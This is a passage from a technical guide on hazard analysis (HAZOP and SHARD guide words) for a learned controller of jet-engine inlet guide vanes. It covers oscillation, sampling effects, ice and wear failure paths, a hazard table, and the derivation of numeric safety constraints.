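With a rate limit $R$ of 30 degrees per second, an oscillation of any frequency can travel about 19 degrees every second without breaking the limit, if its swings stay within the value tolerance. To reduce this travel to 2 degrees, the team would have to set $R$ at about 3 degrees per second, but then the vanes could not open at the 7 degrees per second that acceleration requires.

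The existing guide words do cover the same swing while the engine accelerates. The swing adds to an intended rate of 7 degrees per second and makes the actual rate vary between about −18 and +32, so "reverse" and "more" both apply in every cycle. But each of those rows describes a single departure, so a team reading them might look for something that drives the vanes the wrong way once. Neither row includes the repetition that wears out the actuator.

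"Oscillation" therefore needs its own definition, based on counting reversals of direction. One possibility is at least six reversals within two seconds, each after at least 1 degree of travel, when $u^*$ has no such reversals. The minimum travel excludes small noise, and the minimum count excludes ordinary corrections. The 2-degree swing reverses eight times in two seconds, so it meets the definition. IEC allows extra guide words like this one if the team identifies them before the examination begins.

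### How sampling distorts the rate

The command is an exact number inside the computer, but noise in the speed reading can pass through the controller into it. The achieved position comes from a sensor with noise of its own. If each value has an independent random error with a standard deviation (a typical size) of $\sigma$, the difference between two values has a typical error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Dividing by the time between them gives a typical rate error of

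$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}.$$

Faster sampling therefore makes the calculated rate noisier. Slower sampling averages out fast movements or misses them. The table uses $\sigma$ = 0.05 degrees and applies different sampling times to the 2-degree swing, whose true peak rate is 25.1 degrees per second. The figures are again illustrative.

| Time between samples | Typical noise in the rate (degrees per second) | Highest rate that the samples can show for the swing (degrees per second) |
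|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 14.1 | 25.1 |
| 20 milliseconds | 3.5 | 25.1 |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.7 | 23.5 |
| 250 milliseconds | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 500 milliseconds | 0.1 | 0 |

When the command is sampled every 500 milliseconds, every sample falls at the same point in the swing, so the command appears constant. When it is sampled every 250 milliseconds, the measured rate is 16 degrees per second if the samples happen to fall on the extremes and zero if they fall on the midpoints.

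When samples are 20 milliseconds apart, the noise in the measured rate is larger than $\delta$, the 2 degrees per second that separates a moving command from a frozen one, so a team can't reliably test for "less" or "no" rate by comparing neighbouring samples. Comparing samples five steps apart would reduce the noise to 0.7 degrees per second, but the measured rate would be about 50 milliseconds old. The longer interval is also unsuitable for "more", because it can hide a sudden step. A step of 1 degree is a rate of 50 degrees per second between neighbouring samples, but only 10 over five steps, which is below the limit of 30. The simplest solution is to use neighbouring samples for "more" and the longer interval for "less", "no" and "reverse".

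Rounding causes a similar problem. If the recorder stores angles to the nearest tenth of a degree every 20 milliseconds, the smallest nonzero rate it can show is 5 degrees per second. A steady drift of 1 degree per second then appears as four readings of zero followed by one of 5.

### Timing faults and the SHARD guide words

Pumfrey developed a version of HAZOP for software called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). It examines each communication between parts of a program as information that should have a particular value and arrive at a particular time. It has five guide words. "Omission" means the communication never happens, and "commission" means one happens when it should not. "Early" and "late" mean it happens at the wrong time, and "value" means the information is wrong.

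SHARD offers no further prompts under "value", because Pumfrey found these deviations too specific to each application. The value words defined above supply such prompts for one kind of information, a continuously varying command. Rate is harder to fit in because Pumfrey's initial scheme considered each transmission separately and treated several failures in a row as separate events. Calculating a rate takes at least two transmissions, and identifying an oscillation takes many. In the sudden step from −28 to −25 degrees, each command is acceptable on its own, so a team that asked only about each value could miss the fault.

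In the other direction, several SHARD words show up as deviations in value or rate. Suppose the vanes are opening at 20 degrees per second, with a new command every 20 milliseconds that is 0.4 degrees higher than the one before:

| SHARD guide word | What happens to the vane command | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Omission, one command | The old angle stays for one extra step, then the next command moves 0.8 degrees | Rate falls to 0 and then rises to 40: "no", then "more" |
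| Omission, every third command | The same pattern repeats throughout the movement | Repeated "no" and "more" rate, but no reversals, so not oscillation |
| Omission, all later commands | The vanes stay at the last angle, if the actuator holds it | "No" rate, then a growing value error |
| Commission, repeated command | No effect if the command is an angle; if it means "open by 0.4 degrees", the vanes move twice | None, or "more" rate |
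| Commission, unintended command | A command left over from a test sends the vanes to 0 degrees | Usually "more" rate, and "more" value unless the vanes should be near 0 |

If the whole stream of commands arrives $\tau$ seconds late, the value error is roughly $r^*\tau$. With a delay of one second and an intended rate of 7 degrees per second, the vanes are 7 degrees too far closed while the engine accelerates, and 7 degrees too far open while it slows down at the same rate. The rate is correct during most of either movement, and the delay has no visible effect at a steady speed. A worksheet with only value and rate words would list these errors in separate rows, under "less" and "more", without showing that one delay caused both, so "late" needs its own row. "Early" does too, for instance if the controller opens the vanes in response to the pilot's demand before the engine has sped up.

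Irregular timing can also cause a rate deviation that does not appear in the controller's own records. Suppose the controller calculates a command every 20 milliseconds, each 0.4 degrees more than the last, but the commands reach the actuator alternately 10 and 30 milliseconds apart. The controller's records show a steady 20 degrees per second, while the commanded rate at the actuator alternates between 40 and about 13 degrees per second. A team should therefore calculate the rate from arrival times at the actuator, and also apply the guide words "early" and "late" to individual commands.

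Pumfrey gives a rule for distinguishing lateness from omission in a system with fixed cycles. A communication that arrives at the wrong time but within its own cycle is early or late. One that arrives in a different cycle is an omission in the cycle where it was due and a commission in the cycle where it arrives. This works well for distinct messages. In a study of two missile launchers that used messages to avoid firing together, Pumfrey found that omission and commission could describe any corrupted sequence, whereas timing words alone sometimes could not. The rule is less suited to a delayed vane command. With a one-second delay and a 20-millisecond cycle, every command would be an omission in one cycle and a commission 50 cycles later, although the actuator receives a command in every cycle. It is much clearer to describe the command as late by one second.

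IEC also has the guide words "before" and "after" for the order of events, which need a second signal. If the fuel flow rises before the vanes have opened far enough, both commands may look normal on their own, and no definition based only on $u(t)$ will reveal the problem. STPA, the other hazard analysis method that researchers have extended to learned controllers, also treats timing and order as a separate category.

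These additions can make a list of guide words too long to use. Pumfrey first gave SHARD a detailed table with precise words for each type of data and each way of sending it. A team then tried the approach on an aircraft subsystem that collected maintenance data. They kept finding cases the words did not fit, revised the table and went back over pages they had already finished. They said they would rather have worked with the six basic classes of failure behind the table, and Pumfrey later reduced these to the present five words.

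The vane command is simpler, with one output of one type, so exact definitions are less likely to cause that trouble. They are still more useful for writing the worksheet than for leading the discussion. The leader can ask about "reverse" and let people interpret it as they like. The recorder then writes down whether they meant the wrong sign or the wrong direction of travel because, as Pumfrey points out, a later reader may interpret the guide word alone differently.

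## How does the table link ice, wear and control faults to consequences?

After defining the deviations, a team has to work out the possible causes and consequences of each. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, began this for the guide vanes of a simulated Rolls-Royce Spey engine. Their ten-row table applies "more", "less", "no", "as well as" (meaning oscillation) and "reverse" first to the vane angle and then to its rate of change. Every row lists ice, wear or control faults as the causes, and stall, surge and excess turbine blade temperature as the consequences. The first row also lists shaft over-speed as a consequence.

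The table is enough for an early check on whether a wrong vane angle could endanger the engine, which was its purpose, but it gives an engineer little idea of what to fix. Ice on a vane calls for heat, ice on a temperature probe might call for a second probe, and neither remedy helps with a worn bearing. The rows need to include the steps between each cause and its consequence.

### Two places where the angle can go wrong

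Let $a$ be the achieved position of the vanes, $u$ the command and $u^*$ the intended command. The total error is then

$$a - u^* = (u - u^*) + (a - u).$$

The first bracket is the error in the command, and the second is the vanes' failure to follow it. They need separate checks. Comparing the command with a position sensor's reading will reveal a jammed vane but not a wrong command, because working vanes follow a wrong command too. To catch a wrong command, engineers need an independent estimate of $u^*$, for example from the original schedule and a second speed sensor.

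| Cause | Where the error starts | Likely first deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ice on the inlet temperature probe | Command | "Less" value |
| Ice on the vanes or their linkage | Vanes | "No" rate |
| Worn linkage | Vanes | A small value error, or oscillation |
| Worn hydraulic pump | Vanes | "Less" rate |
| Wrong or late speed reading | Command | "More" or "less" value |
| Stuck valve or lost hydraulic pressure | Vanes | "No" rate |
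| Software error | Command | Any, including a missing command |
| Wrong learned mapping | Command | "More" or "less" value at some speeds |

The second bracket is rarely zero, even on a healthy engine. Kurd and Kelly note that actuators can't usually position guide vanes very precisely, so a small mismatch doesn't prove there is a fault.

### Ice

Cloud droplets can stay liquid below 0°C and freeze when they hit metal. On the guide vanes, ice can bridge the narrow gap between a vane and the casing, or build up around the linkage. Where a single ring turns all the vanes, a few frozen ones may keep the rest from turning. The vanes then stay where they are, even though the command is correct and the ram is pushing.

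Ice on a sensor works differently. Engineers correct the measured shaft speed $N$ for the temperature $T$ of the incoming air, because the airflow over the blades depends on both. With $T$ in kelvin, the corrected speed is

$$N_c = N\sqrt{\frac{288}{T}}.$$

A probe covered in melting ice tends to read about 0°C however cold the air is. If the air is at −30°C and the shaft turns at 80 per cent, the true corrected speed is 87.1 per cent, but the iced probe's reading gives 82.2 per cent. If the vane schedule uses corrected speed, the controller commands −25.5 degrees instead of −19.7. The vanes are then 5.7 degrees too far closed, just outside the 5-degree tolerance, and the position sensor's reading matches the command throughout.

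### Wear

Wear in the linkage opens a gap between parts that used to fit closely. With 2 degrees of slack, the ram can travel the equivalent of 2 degrees after each reversal before the vanes move. A position sensor on the ram can't detect this slack because it measures only the ram's movement, not what happens further along the linkage. GE's industrial turbine has its sensors on the actuators, and so does the wind turbine that Stirrup, Chamberlin and Curran (2015) examined for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in *Scaled Wind Farm Technology Hydraulic System Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*.

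Rough or dirty bearings add friction, which makes a vane stick until the force on it builds up, then jump. If the command is to open at 7 degrees per second, vanes that stick until they are 1.4 degrees behind stand still for 0.2 seconds. If they then catch up within one 20-millisecond step, they move at over 70 degrees per second. The command was smooth, but the achieved position shows "no" rate followed by "more".

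Wear also causes delay. A ram's speed is the flow of hydraulic fluid into it divided by its piston area, and a worn pump delivers less flow because some fluid leaks back inside it. Vanes that can move at only 5 degrees per second will fall behind a command to open at 7. Wear may also lower the pressure. *Review of Fault Detection and Diagnosis Methods including Failure Root Causes* (Bhola, Wrat and colleagues) describes a laboratory test in which fine dust wore down a gear pump until its pressure halved, from 100 bar to 50. A ram at half its normal pressure has half its normal force, so friction it used to overcome might stop it.

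### Control faults

The word "control" covers faults in both brackets. Bad sensor data belongs in the first bracket. If the speed sensor reads 75 per cent when the engine is at 80 per cent, the controller closes the vanes 5.8 degrees too far. A late reading makes the vanes lag behind a changing speed, just as a late command does.

Kurd and Kelly's guarantee for their network does not cover errors in its input. They made a separate table for the speed input, and they call the network's output safe only if its input is free of hazards. A network could therefore pass every check on its own mapping and still send the wrong angle. A software error, such as a reversed sign or an old value left in memory, can also corrupt the command after the network has calculated it correctly.

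Actuator failure belongs in the second bracket, and from the outside it can look like ice. In *IGV Does Not Reach Minimum Operating Angle After Offline Compressor Washing*, a thread on the engineers' forum Control.com, the guide vanes of an industrial gas turbine stopped at 40 degrees, short of their minimum angle. One engineer studied the control logic and suggested that the main hydraulic pump had stopped as the turbine slowed, leaving no pressure to move the vanes. The diagnosis was tentative, but it shows why "vanes stuck" is a poor entry for the cause column.

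A wrong learned mapping can arise even from good training data. Kurd and Kelly's network consists of if-then rules, each covering a range of shaft speeds, and the ranges overlap so that neighbouring rules blend. On their scale a larger angle means more closed vanes, and the conventional schedule goes from 32 degrees below 78 per cent speed to 10 degrees above 91. They trained the network on 91 evenly spaced samples of this schedule and let it add rules. One new rule covered speeds from 75 to 92 per cent and gave an angle of 29 degrees. Training had met its error target, but when they analysed the rule they limited its angle to at most 20 degrees, and they had to train the network further. Blending may have kept the overall command close to the schedule, which would explain why the average error was a poor check on the rule.

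### What a wrong angle does to the engine

Vanes that are too far open at low speed risk surge, and vanes that are too far closed at high speed reduce thrust. In the second case, if the fuel flow stays the same, the gas also gets hotter because there is less air to heat. A fuel controller that adds fuel to recover the lost thrust raises the temperature further. According to Kurd and Kelly, excess temperature erodes the turbine blades.

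Over-speed, which Kurd and Kelly define as a shaft exceeding 101 per cent, is also consistent with vanes that are too far closed. Closed vanes turn the air in the direction the blades are moving, so the blades do less work on it and the shaft may speed up unless the fuel controller intervenes. Kurd and Kelly list over-speed only under "more" value, which matches this explanation because "more" on their scale means further closed. In the running example, "more" means further open, so over-speed belongs under "less".

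Small changes in the schedule can matter a good deal. In their simulation, a schedule tuned for performance raised average thrust by 6 per cent, from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons, but cut the surge margin of the high-pressure compressor from 6.96 to 5.19 per cent. The required margin is 5 per cent, so the new schedule used up nine-tenths of the spare margin.

### The completed table

All nine rows below are constructed for the running example. The deviations are adapted from Kurd and Kelly's table, and the causes expand on their three words. The safeguards are typical, but a team would have to confirm them for a real engine.

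| Deviation | Causes | Local effect | Engine-level consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More" value | Speed sensor reads high; learned mapping wrong at low speed | Vanes too far open for the speed | Front stages stall; surge margin falls, possibly to the point of surge | Fixed limits on the angle, which miss errors inside the range | Compare the command with the schedule, using a second speed sensor |
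| "Less" value | Iced temperature probe; speed sensor reads low | Vanes too far closed for the speed | Less thrust, hotter turbine, possible over-speed | Turbine temperature limit; over-speed governor | Heat the probe and compare it with another |
| "No" value | Controller's program stops; wire breaks | Vanes hold their last angle or go to a default | None at steady speed; surge or lost thrust once the speed changes | Timer that restarts a stopped program | Choose what the vanes should do in each phase of flight |
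| "Reverse" value | Sign error in new software | At 98 per cent speed, vanes 11.5 degrees too far open | Lower surge margin or less thrust, depending on speed | Fixed limits on the angle | Test new software at low, medium and full speed |
| "More" rate | Flickering speed reading; sticking vanes that suddenly come free | Ram or vanes jerk | Disturbed airflow; extra load on the linkage | Rate limit on the command, which has no effect on sticking vanes | Smooth the speed reading; measure friction at inspections |
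| "Less" rate | Worn pump; cold or dirty hydraulic fluid | Vanes lag behind the command | Too far open as the engine slows, too far closed as it accelerates | Low-pressure alarm | Time a full movement of the vanes before flight |
| "No" rate | Ice on the vanes; stuck valve; lost hydraulic pressure | Vanes stay where they are | Surge if they stay open at low speed; lost thrust if they stay closed at high speed | Hot-air anti-icing; comparison of command and position | Restrict acceleration while command and position disagree |
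| "Reverse" rate | Hydraulic lines swapped during maintenance | Each correction adds to the error until the vanes reach one end of their travel | Surge or lost thrust, depending on which end | Comparison of commanded and measured rates | Move the vanes both ways after maintenance |
| Oscillation | Slack in the linkage | Vanes swing around the right angle | Fluctuating surge margin; faster wear | None if the swings stay within tolerance | Count reversals; measure the slack |

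The action for "no" value is hard to settle for an aircraft engine. On the wind turbine in Stirrup and colleagues' study, a loss of power sets the valves so that the blades can't turn towards their working angle. The blades turn edge-on to the wind ("feather") instead, and the rotor slows down. An aircraft engine has no equally safe vane angle. Closing the vanes protects it against surge but reduces thrust, which would be a bad trade-off during take-off and quite a good one during descent.

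The team should also check whether the cause in a row could disable the safeguard in the same row. The wind turbine has a safeguard that needs no hydraulic pressure, because the wind pushes the blades towards feather. But the ram can move only if fluid can leave one side of it and enter the other, so a blockage in either line could disable the safeguard. Hot-air anti-icing could have a similar weakness, because it usually takes its air from the compressor, and that air is cooler at low engine speed.

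### From ice to surge

Suppose an engine is running at 90 per cent speed in cloud, with its vanes correctly at −16.3 degrees, and ice locks them there. The pilot reduces thrust and the engine slows to 70 per cent over four seconds. The controller correctly commands the vanes to close at 5.8 degrees per second, to −39.7 degrees. The vanes don't move, so the guide word "no" applies to the rate of the achieved position from the start. The vanes are more than 5 degrees too far open after 0.9 seconds, and 23.3 degrees by the end.

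The engine might run on like this without surging. The danger grows when the pilot asks for thrust again. Extra fuel heats the gas at once, but the heavy shaft takes time to speed up, so the pressure behind the compressor rises before the airflow does, and the compressor moves towards its surge line. Say the margin would be 6.6 per cent with the vanes in the right place, the open vanes lower the pressure ratio at which surge begins by 4 per cent, and the extra fuel raises the actual ratio by 3 per cent. These are made-up figures, but they show how the effects combine:

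$$\frac{1.066 \times 0.96}{1.03} - 1 \approx -0.6\%.$$

A negative margin means surge. The stuck vanes alone would have left a margin of 2.3 per cent, and the acceleration alone 3.5 per cent. An analyst who considered only steady running could record just a loss of margin in this row. The row should therefore include its phase of flight. It should also cover both directions, because vanes that freeze closed before an acceleration mainly cause lost thrust and a hot turbine.

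Comparing the commanded and measured vane positions is a good safeguard only if it detects a fault fast enough. The Sandia wind turbine shuts down if the commanded and measured blade positions differ by more than 10 per cent for more than 10 seconds. Under the same rule, the vanes, which have a 50-degree range, would have to be more than 5 degrees off for more than 10 seconds, so the alarm would sound almost 11 seconds after the engine began to slow. If the pilot called for thrust after six seconds, the engine would surge before the alarm sounded.

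The turbine also has an alarm that compares commanded and measured rates. On the engine, a similar alarm could detect the jam within a fraction of a second, while the command is moving and the vanes are not. Once the engine settles at 70 per cent, both rates are zero and the comparison can no longer detect the jam, so the engine needs the position check too.

### From a worn linkage to more wear

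Slack produces oscillation only if something keeps driving the vanes back and forth. The ram's own control loop can do this, even while the network's command stays constant, if the position sensor is on the vanes' side of the gap. When the vanes are slightly off target, the loop moves the ram across the gap. The ram meets the far side with some speed and carries the vanes past the target. The loop then reverses the ram, which crosses the gap again.

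If the sensor is on the ram's side of the gap, this loop can't form. The ram settles at the commanded position while the air pushes the vanes around within the slack. The same worn part then belongs under "more" or "less" value. Oscillation can also develop more slowly through the engine, because the vane angle affects the airflow, the airflow affects the shaft speed, and the shaft speed changes the command, so the command oscillates as well.

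A simple model shows how oscillation and wear can feed each other. Let $b$ be the slack in degrees, and suppose the vanes swing at frequency $f$ with an amplitude $\alpha b$ that is proportional to the slack. They travel $4f\alpha b$ degrees every second. If each degree of travel adds $c$ degrees of slack, then

$$\frac{db}{dt} = 4f\alpha c\,b, \qquad b(t) = b_0 e^{4f\alpha c t}.$$

The slack doubles every $\ln 2 / (4f\alpha c)$ seconds. With two swings per second, $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 10^{-7}$, the doubling time is about 240 hours, so half a degree of slack would become two degrees after about 480 hours of oscillation. Real wear is less regular. Friction may prevent the oscillation until the slack passes some threshold, so a linkage could wear slowly for years and then deteriorate within weeks.

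Both halves of the loop have some support. In *Optimal and Robust Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbines*, Mousavi (2023) discusses controllers whose commands switch rapidly around a target. This switching can increase wear in moving parts, and he adds that the problem appears when the system is already faulty. For the other half, looseness that leads to wear, Bhola and colleagues describe gear pumps in which a loose bearing let the gear teeth touch metal to metal and wear down. Neither study involves guide vanes, but the mechanical sequence is the same.

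### One cause in several rows

A fall in hydraulic pressure first slows the vanes ("less" rate). Further loss may stop them ("no" rate), and in either case the angle drifts from the schedule. If the same pump supplies the actuators for the exhaust nozzle, the nozzle's table needs to list the same cause. If the three rows are treated separately, each with its own remedy, readers could miss that one pressure sensor might cover them all.

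In May 2014 one of the three turbines at Sandia's test site in Lubbock, Texas, lost its rotor and the housing behind it, which fell and threw blade debris as far as 170 metres. Nobody was hurt. In Sandia's study, Stirrup and colleagues then examined hydraulic failures that could let a turbine over-speed. Blade pitch and the brake can each stop the rotor, but both use hydraulic pressure from the same pump, so the team wanted to know whether one failure could disable both. They divided the system into six nodes, each sharing at least one component with its neighbours, and copied the failures found in one node into the tables for the adjacent ones. A team could connect the tables for the vane command, the actuator and the fuel supply in the same way.

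Ice can produce two errors that cancel. In the earlier example of an engine in −30°C air, the vanes are correctly at −19.7 degrees. Ice jams them there and also covers the temperature probe, so the command moves to −25.5 degrees. The comparison then shows the vanes 5.7 degrees out of position, although their angle is correct. A mechanic who trusted the alarm would free the vanes, and the controller would then move them to the wrong angle.

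### Failure records from wind turbines

A wind turbine's pitch system is a useful comparison because it also uses hydraulic rams to turn blades to a commanded angle. Wrat, Bhola and colleagues (2025), in *Review of Fault Detection and Diagnosis Methods Including Failure Root Causes*, gather figures on how often these systems fail. In data published in 2011 for a 2-megawatt design, the pitch system accounted for up to 23 per cent of downtime and 21 per cent of failures. A 2015 study of 2- to 4-megawatt turbines attributed 13 per cent of failures to it. Repairs took technicians 9 to 25 hours of work, not counting the wait for parts.

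The second part of the review, by Bhola and colleagues, names contamination and poor maintenance as the main root causes in pumps, valves, hoses and other supply components. It cites a survey of off-road machinery that traced 70 to 80 per cent of hydraulic failures to operation and maintenance, including dirty or unsuitable fluid, and found that the damage was mostly wear. This suggests that an action in the vane table like "replace the worn pump" is not enough. If dirt wore out the first pump, it will wear out the replacement too, so the team should also ask for filter checks and fluid samples.

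The wind turbine percentages don't carry over to jet engines, because a wind turbine has a few very large blades and stands outdoors for years, whereas guide vanes are small and engineers inspect aircraft engines regularly. The figures do make it more credible that the wear and actuator faults in the table happen in practice. The ice entries rest only on physical reasoning, and none of the nine rows comes from the investigation of a real engine accident.

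### How learning can hide wear

Kurd and Kelly present adaptation to a degrading engine as one of their network's main attractions, but the same ability can conceal the degradation. Suppose the linkage wears or bends so that, for every 1,000 hours of running, the vanes sit one degree further closed than the ram's position implies. The network keeps learning in service from examples chosen to give the best thrust. As the vanes drift towards closed, slightly more open commands give the best thrust, and the network learns to send them.

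After 4,000 hours the vanes are 4 degrees out. At 80 per cent speed the network commands −24 degrees and the vanes sit at −28, the correct angle. In terms of the two brackets, an error of +4 in the command cancels an error of −4 in the vanes. The sensor on the ram reads −24, which matches the command. Thrust and temperature are normal, so nobody has a reason to inspect the linkage.

The correction reaches its limit at full speed, where the vanes should be at +4.5 degrees. They stop at +0.5 because the ram is at the end of its travel and can't open them further. The first symptom of four thousand hours of wear is therefore too little thrust when the pilot demands full thrust.

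An ordinary feedback loop can also hide a fault like this without learning, by slightly increasing its control effort. Mousavi designs wind turbine controllers specifically to keep working well despite faulty sensors and actuators. That is valuable while the machine has to keep running, but it becomes a problem if engineers also use performance to decide when to repair the machine. Fixed alarm thresholds may not help much, since Wrat and colleagues criticise them for missing early faults and ignoring ageing.

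Kurd and Kelly suggest using learning to expose wear instead. An advisory network could train on pairs of shaft speed and achieved vane position to learn how the worn machine behaves, and engineers could compare that with the schedule. This works only if the sensor measures the vanes themselves. Kurd and Kelly also propose logging each time that learning would take the controller past a safety limit, since repeated entries may mean that the actuator is no longer reaching the desired position. With a 5-degree limit, however, the log would not record the 4-degree correction in the example.

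A more sensitive check is to store the original schedule and record how far the learned command has moved from it at a few fixed speeds. In the example, a warning set at 2 degrees would come after 2,000 hours. The drift might have a harmless cause, such as a better schedule or ordinary ageing of the compressor, so somebody would still have to measure the linkage.

The record is also useful after the repair. A new linkage removes the 4-degree error at once, but the network keeps adding its correction. At 65 per cent speed the vanes would then sit at −41.5 degrees instead of fully closed at −45.5. The repaired engine would therefore have less surge margin than the worn one until the network relearned the schedule or an engineer reset it.

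## How does a row of the table become a safety constraint?

The action column of the vane table contains entries such as "smooth the speed reading". An engineer could do that and still not know whether the reading was smooth enough. A safety constraint is exact enough for a test to show whether the controller meets it. To write one, the team takes the deviation in a row, decides how much of it the engine can tolerate and states the limit as an inequality. Most of these limits apply to the command, but some have to apply to the vanes or to another controller.

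In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give "the system should be safe" as an example of a constraint too vague to test. They built a tool that uses a language model to draft STPA hazard analyses. The tool creates an empty constraint slot for every unsafe control action, so the model can't omit one. A HAZOP team could similarly require every row to have a constraint or a written reason for not having one.

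### From guide words to inequalities

Let $x_k$ be the measured engine speed at step $k$, $u_k$ the command, $u^*_k$ the intended command and $\Delta t$ the 20 milliseconds between steps. The limits below use the tolerances from the running example.

| Row | Constraint | Limit for the vanes |
|---|---|---|
| "More" value | $u_k \le u_{\max}(x_k)$ | At most 5 degrees further open than the schedule |
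| "Less" value | $u_k \ge u_{\min}(x_k)$ | At most 5 degrees further closed than the schedule |
| "No" value | If no valid command arrives within a time $T$, a fallback takes over | $T$ = 0.14 seconds |
| "Reverse" value | The command has the right sign | Negative whenever the speed is below 95 per cent |
| "More" rate | $\lvert u_k - u_{k-1} \rvert \le R\,\Delta t$ | At most 0.6 degrees per step |
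| "Less" rate | None of its own | Covered by the value limits and a check on the vanes' position |
| "No" rate | The command moves when the speed does | At least 1 degree for every 2 points of speed |
| "Reverse" rate | The command does not move against the intended direction | At most 0.1 seconds in the wrong direction |
| Oscillation | Limited reversals or limited travel in a time window | At most five reversals, or 6 degrees of excess travel, in 2 seconds |

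The limits on value must depend on engine speed, since a fixed range would accept fully open vanes at 65 per cent speed. The schedule also depends on inlet temperature, which this example leaves out.

The sign condition adds little when the value limits work, since they already reject any sign error larger than 5 degrees. But it needs only a rough speed reading, so a very simple backup device could check it. At 95 per cent speed the correct angle is −10.5 degrees, so no command within tolerance is positive.

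There is no minimum rate because a command that has run ahead of the schedule should slow down. For the same reason, the "no" and "reverse" conditions need an exception for a command that holds steady until the schedule catches up or turns back towards it.

The team sets the timeout from the error it will accept while the command is missing. If the correct angle is changing at 7 degrees per second, vanes that hold still for 0.14 seconds fall about 1 degree behind. The fallback could be the original schedule, running on a separate processor with its own speed sensor. If the last command was 5 degrees off the schedule, the vanes need another 0.17 seconds to reach the scheduled angle at 30 degrees per second. The team should keep the limit of 0.6 degrees per step even after a gap, because multiplying 30 degrees per second by the full 0.14 seconds would allow a sudden step of 4.2 degrees.

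For oscillation, total travel alone is a poor measure because a large acceleration also moves the vanes a long way. The team can subtract the travel that the schedule calls for:

$$\sum_i \lvert u_i - u_{i-1} \rvert - \sum_i \lvert u^*_i - u^*_{i-1} \rvert \le 6 \text{ degrees},$$

where both sums cover the last 2 seconds. The sampling interval matters here too. If each value has a random error of 0.05 degrees, a hundred samples taken 20 milliseconds apart show about 5.6 degrees of travel even when nothing moves. Twenty samples taken 100 milliseconds apart show about 1.1 degrees, while the 2-degree swing from the earlier example still shows about 29. The intended command in this formula should come from a second speed sensor. Otherwise a flickering reading would move both sums together and the check would find nothing wrong.

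The limit is worth having even when the swings never bring the engine near surge. Mousavi notes that rapid switching of a control signal causes wear, uses more power, and can produce waste heat in electrical circuits.

### Why ice on the vanes needs a different constraint

In the earlier example of frozen vanes, the command met every condition in the table, but the vanes stayed where they were. A tighter limit on the command would not have moved them, and might have made a correct command wrong. The constraint has to cover the gap between the command and the achieved position $a_k$:

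$$\lvert a_k - u_k \rvert \le 3 \text{ degrees, except for periods shorter than } 0.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

The exception is necessary because healthy vanes also lag the command. Suppose the ram follows the command 0.15 seconds late. At 7 degrees per second, the gap between them is about 1 degree. At the limit of 30 degrees per second, it is 4.5 degrees, and when the vanes cross the steep last part of the schedule, the gap stays above 3 degrees for about a third of a second. A check without the exception would raise a false alarm at almost every full acceleration.

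With these settings, the check detects the frozen vanes 0.9 seconds after the engine begins to slow, when they are 5.3 degrees out of position. The rule from the Sandia wind turbine would have taken almost 11 seconds.

The constraint needs a second half that applies to another part of the engine, because detection alone does not prevent surge and the vane controller can do nothing more once the vanes are stuck. While the gap persists, the fuel controller must limit how quickly it adds fuel. In the earlier example, the pilot asks for thrust after six seconds, when this limit has been in force for about five. The limit slows the engine's response to the pilot, so the team would have to decide how much thrust the engine must still deliver during a go-around or a climb away from terrain.

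### From a surge margin to a vane limit

So far, the 5-degree limit has been an assumption, but a team should be able to derive it from the hazard. The derivation starts from the surge margin of 6.6 per cent that Kurd and colleagues give as the objective for normal operation. The other figures are illustrative, and a team would need compressor tests to replace them.

Suppose that at 70 per cent speed, with the vanes exactly on schedule, the compressor has a margin of 8.6 per cent. It can lose 2 percentage points before it reaches the required 6.6 per cent. This is close to the 1.96 points that the original schedule left spare in Kurd and Kelly's simulation.

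Next, the team needs to know how much margin each degree of opening costs. In the ice example, 23.3 degrees cost 4.3 points, or 0.18 points per degree. Using a more cautious 0.25, the vanes can be at most

$$\frac{8.6 - 6.6}{0.25} = 8 \text{ degrees}$$

too far open. This limit applies to the actual vanes at the actual engine speed. The controller knows only a measured speed, and it sets only a command, so the team has to subtract an allowance for each difference.

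| Source of error | Assumption | Allowance (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | Reads up to 0.5 points too high, where the schedule rises by 1.17 degrees per point | 0.6 |
| Vane position | Vanes sit up to 1 degree further open than commanded | 1.0 |
| Delay | Vanes respond 0.2 seconds after the speed changes, while the right angle falls at 7 degrees per second | 1.4 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

That leaves 5 degrees. The schedule at 70 per cent speed is −39.7 degrees, so the command must not exceed −34.7.

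All three errors will rarely be at their largest at once. If they were independent and random, the team could take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.8 degrees, and allow 6.2. But the delay is not random, because it affects the vanes every time the engine slows quickly. Combining only the first two errors in this way and adding the delay in full gives a limit of 5.4 degrees, which is only slightly higher than the limit from adding all three worst cases together.

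The team also has to specify when the 6.6 per cent margin requirement applies. In the ice example, an acceleration raised the pressure ratio by 3 per cent. Even with the vanes on schedule, that would reduce a margin of 8.6 per cent to 5.4 per cent, which is below the requirement. The derivation therefore treats 6.6 per cent as a requirement for steady running that includes a reserve for accelerations. With the vanes at their limit, the same acceleration would leave a margin of 3.5 per cent.

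The limit on the command depends heavily on the spare margin. If the compressor had 1 point to spare instead of 2, the vanes could be at most 4 degrees too far open, and the limit would fall from 5 degrees to 1. Kurd and Kelly's performance-tuned schedule left only 0.19 points, or less than 1 degree. The allowances alone come to 3 degrees, so under these assumptions even a controller that followed the tuned schedule perfectly would break the constraint. The team would then have to change the schedule, improve the sensors or justify requiring less margin.

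These numbers do not hold at other speeds. Above 98 per cent, the schedule rises by 5.75 degrees per point, so the same speed sensor error takes up 2.9 degrees instead of 0.6, though open vanes are much less likely to cause a stall there. The team has to repeat the derivation for each range of speeds. It also has to do a similar derivation for "less" value, starting from the thrust the aircraft needs and the turbine's temperature limit.

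### When two constraints conflict

A controller can face two reasonable constraints that it cannot meet at the same time. Suppose the upper limit on the vane angle also depends on the airflow into the engine, and a disturbance lowers that limit from −10 to −30 degrees in half a second. The lower limit stays at −40. The upper limit is then falling at 40 degrees per second, but the command may change by only 30 degrees per second.

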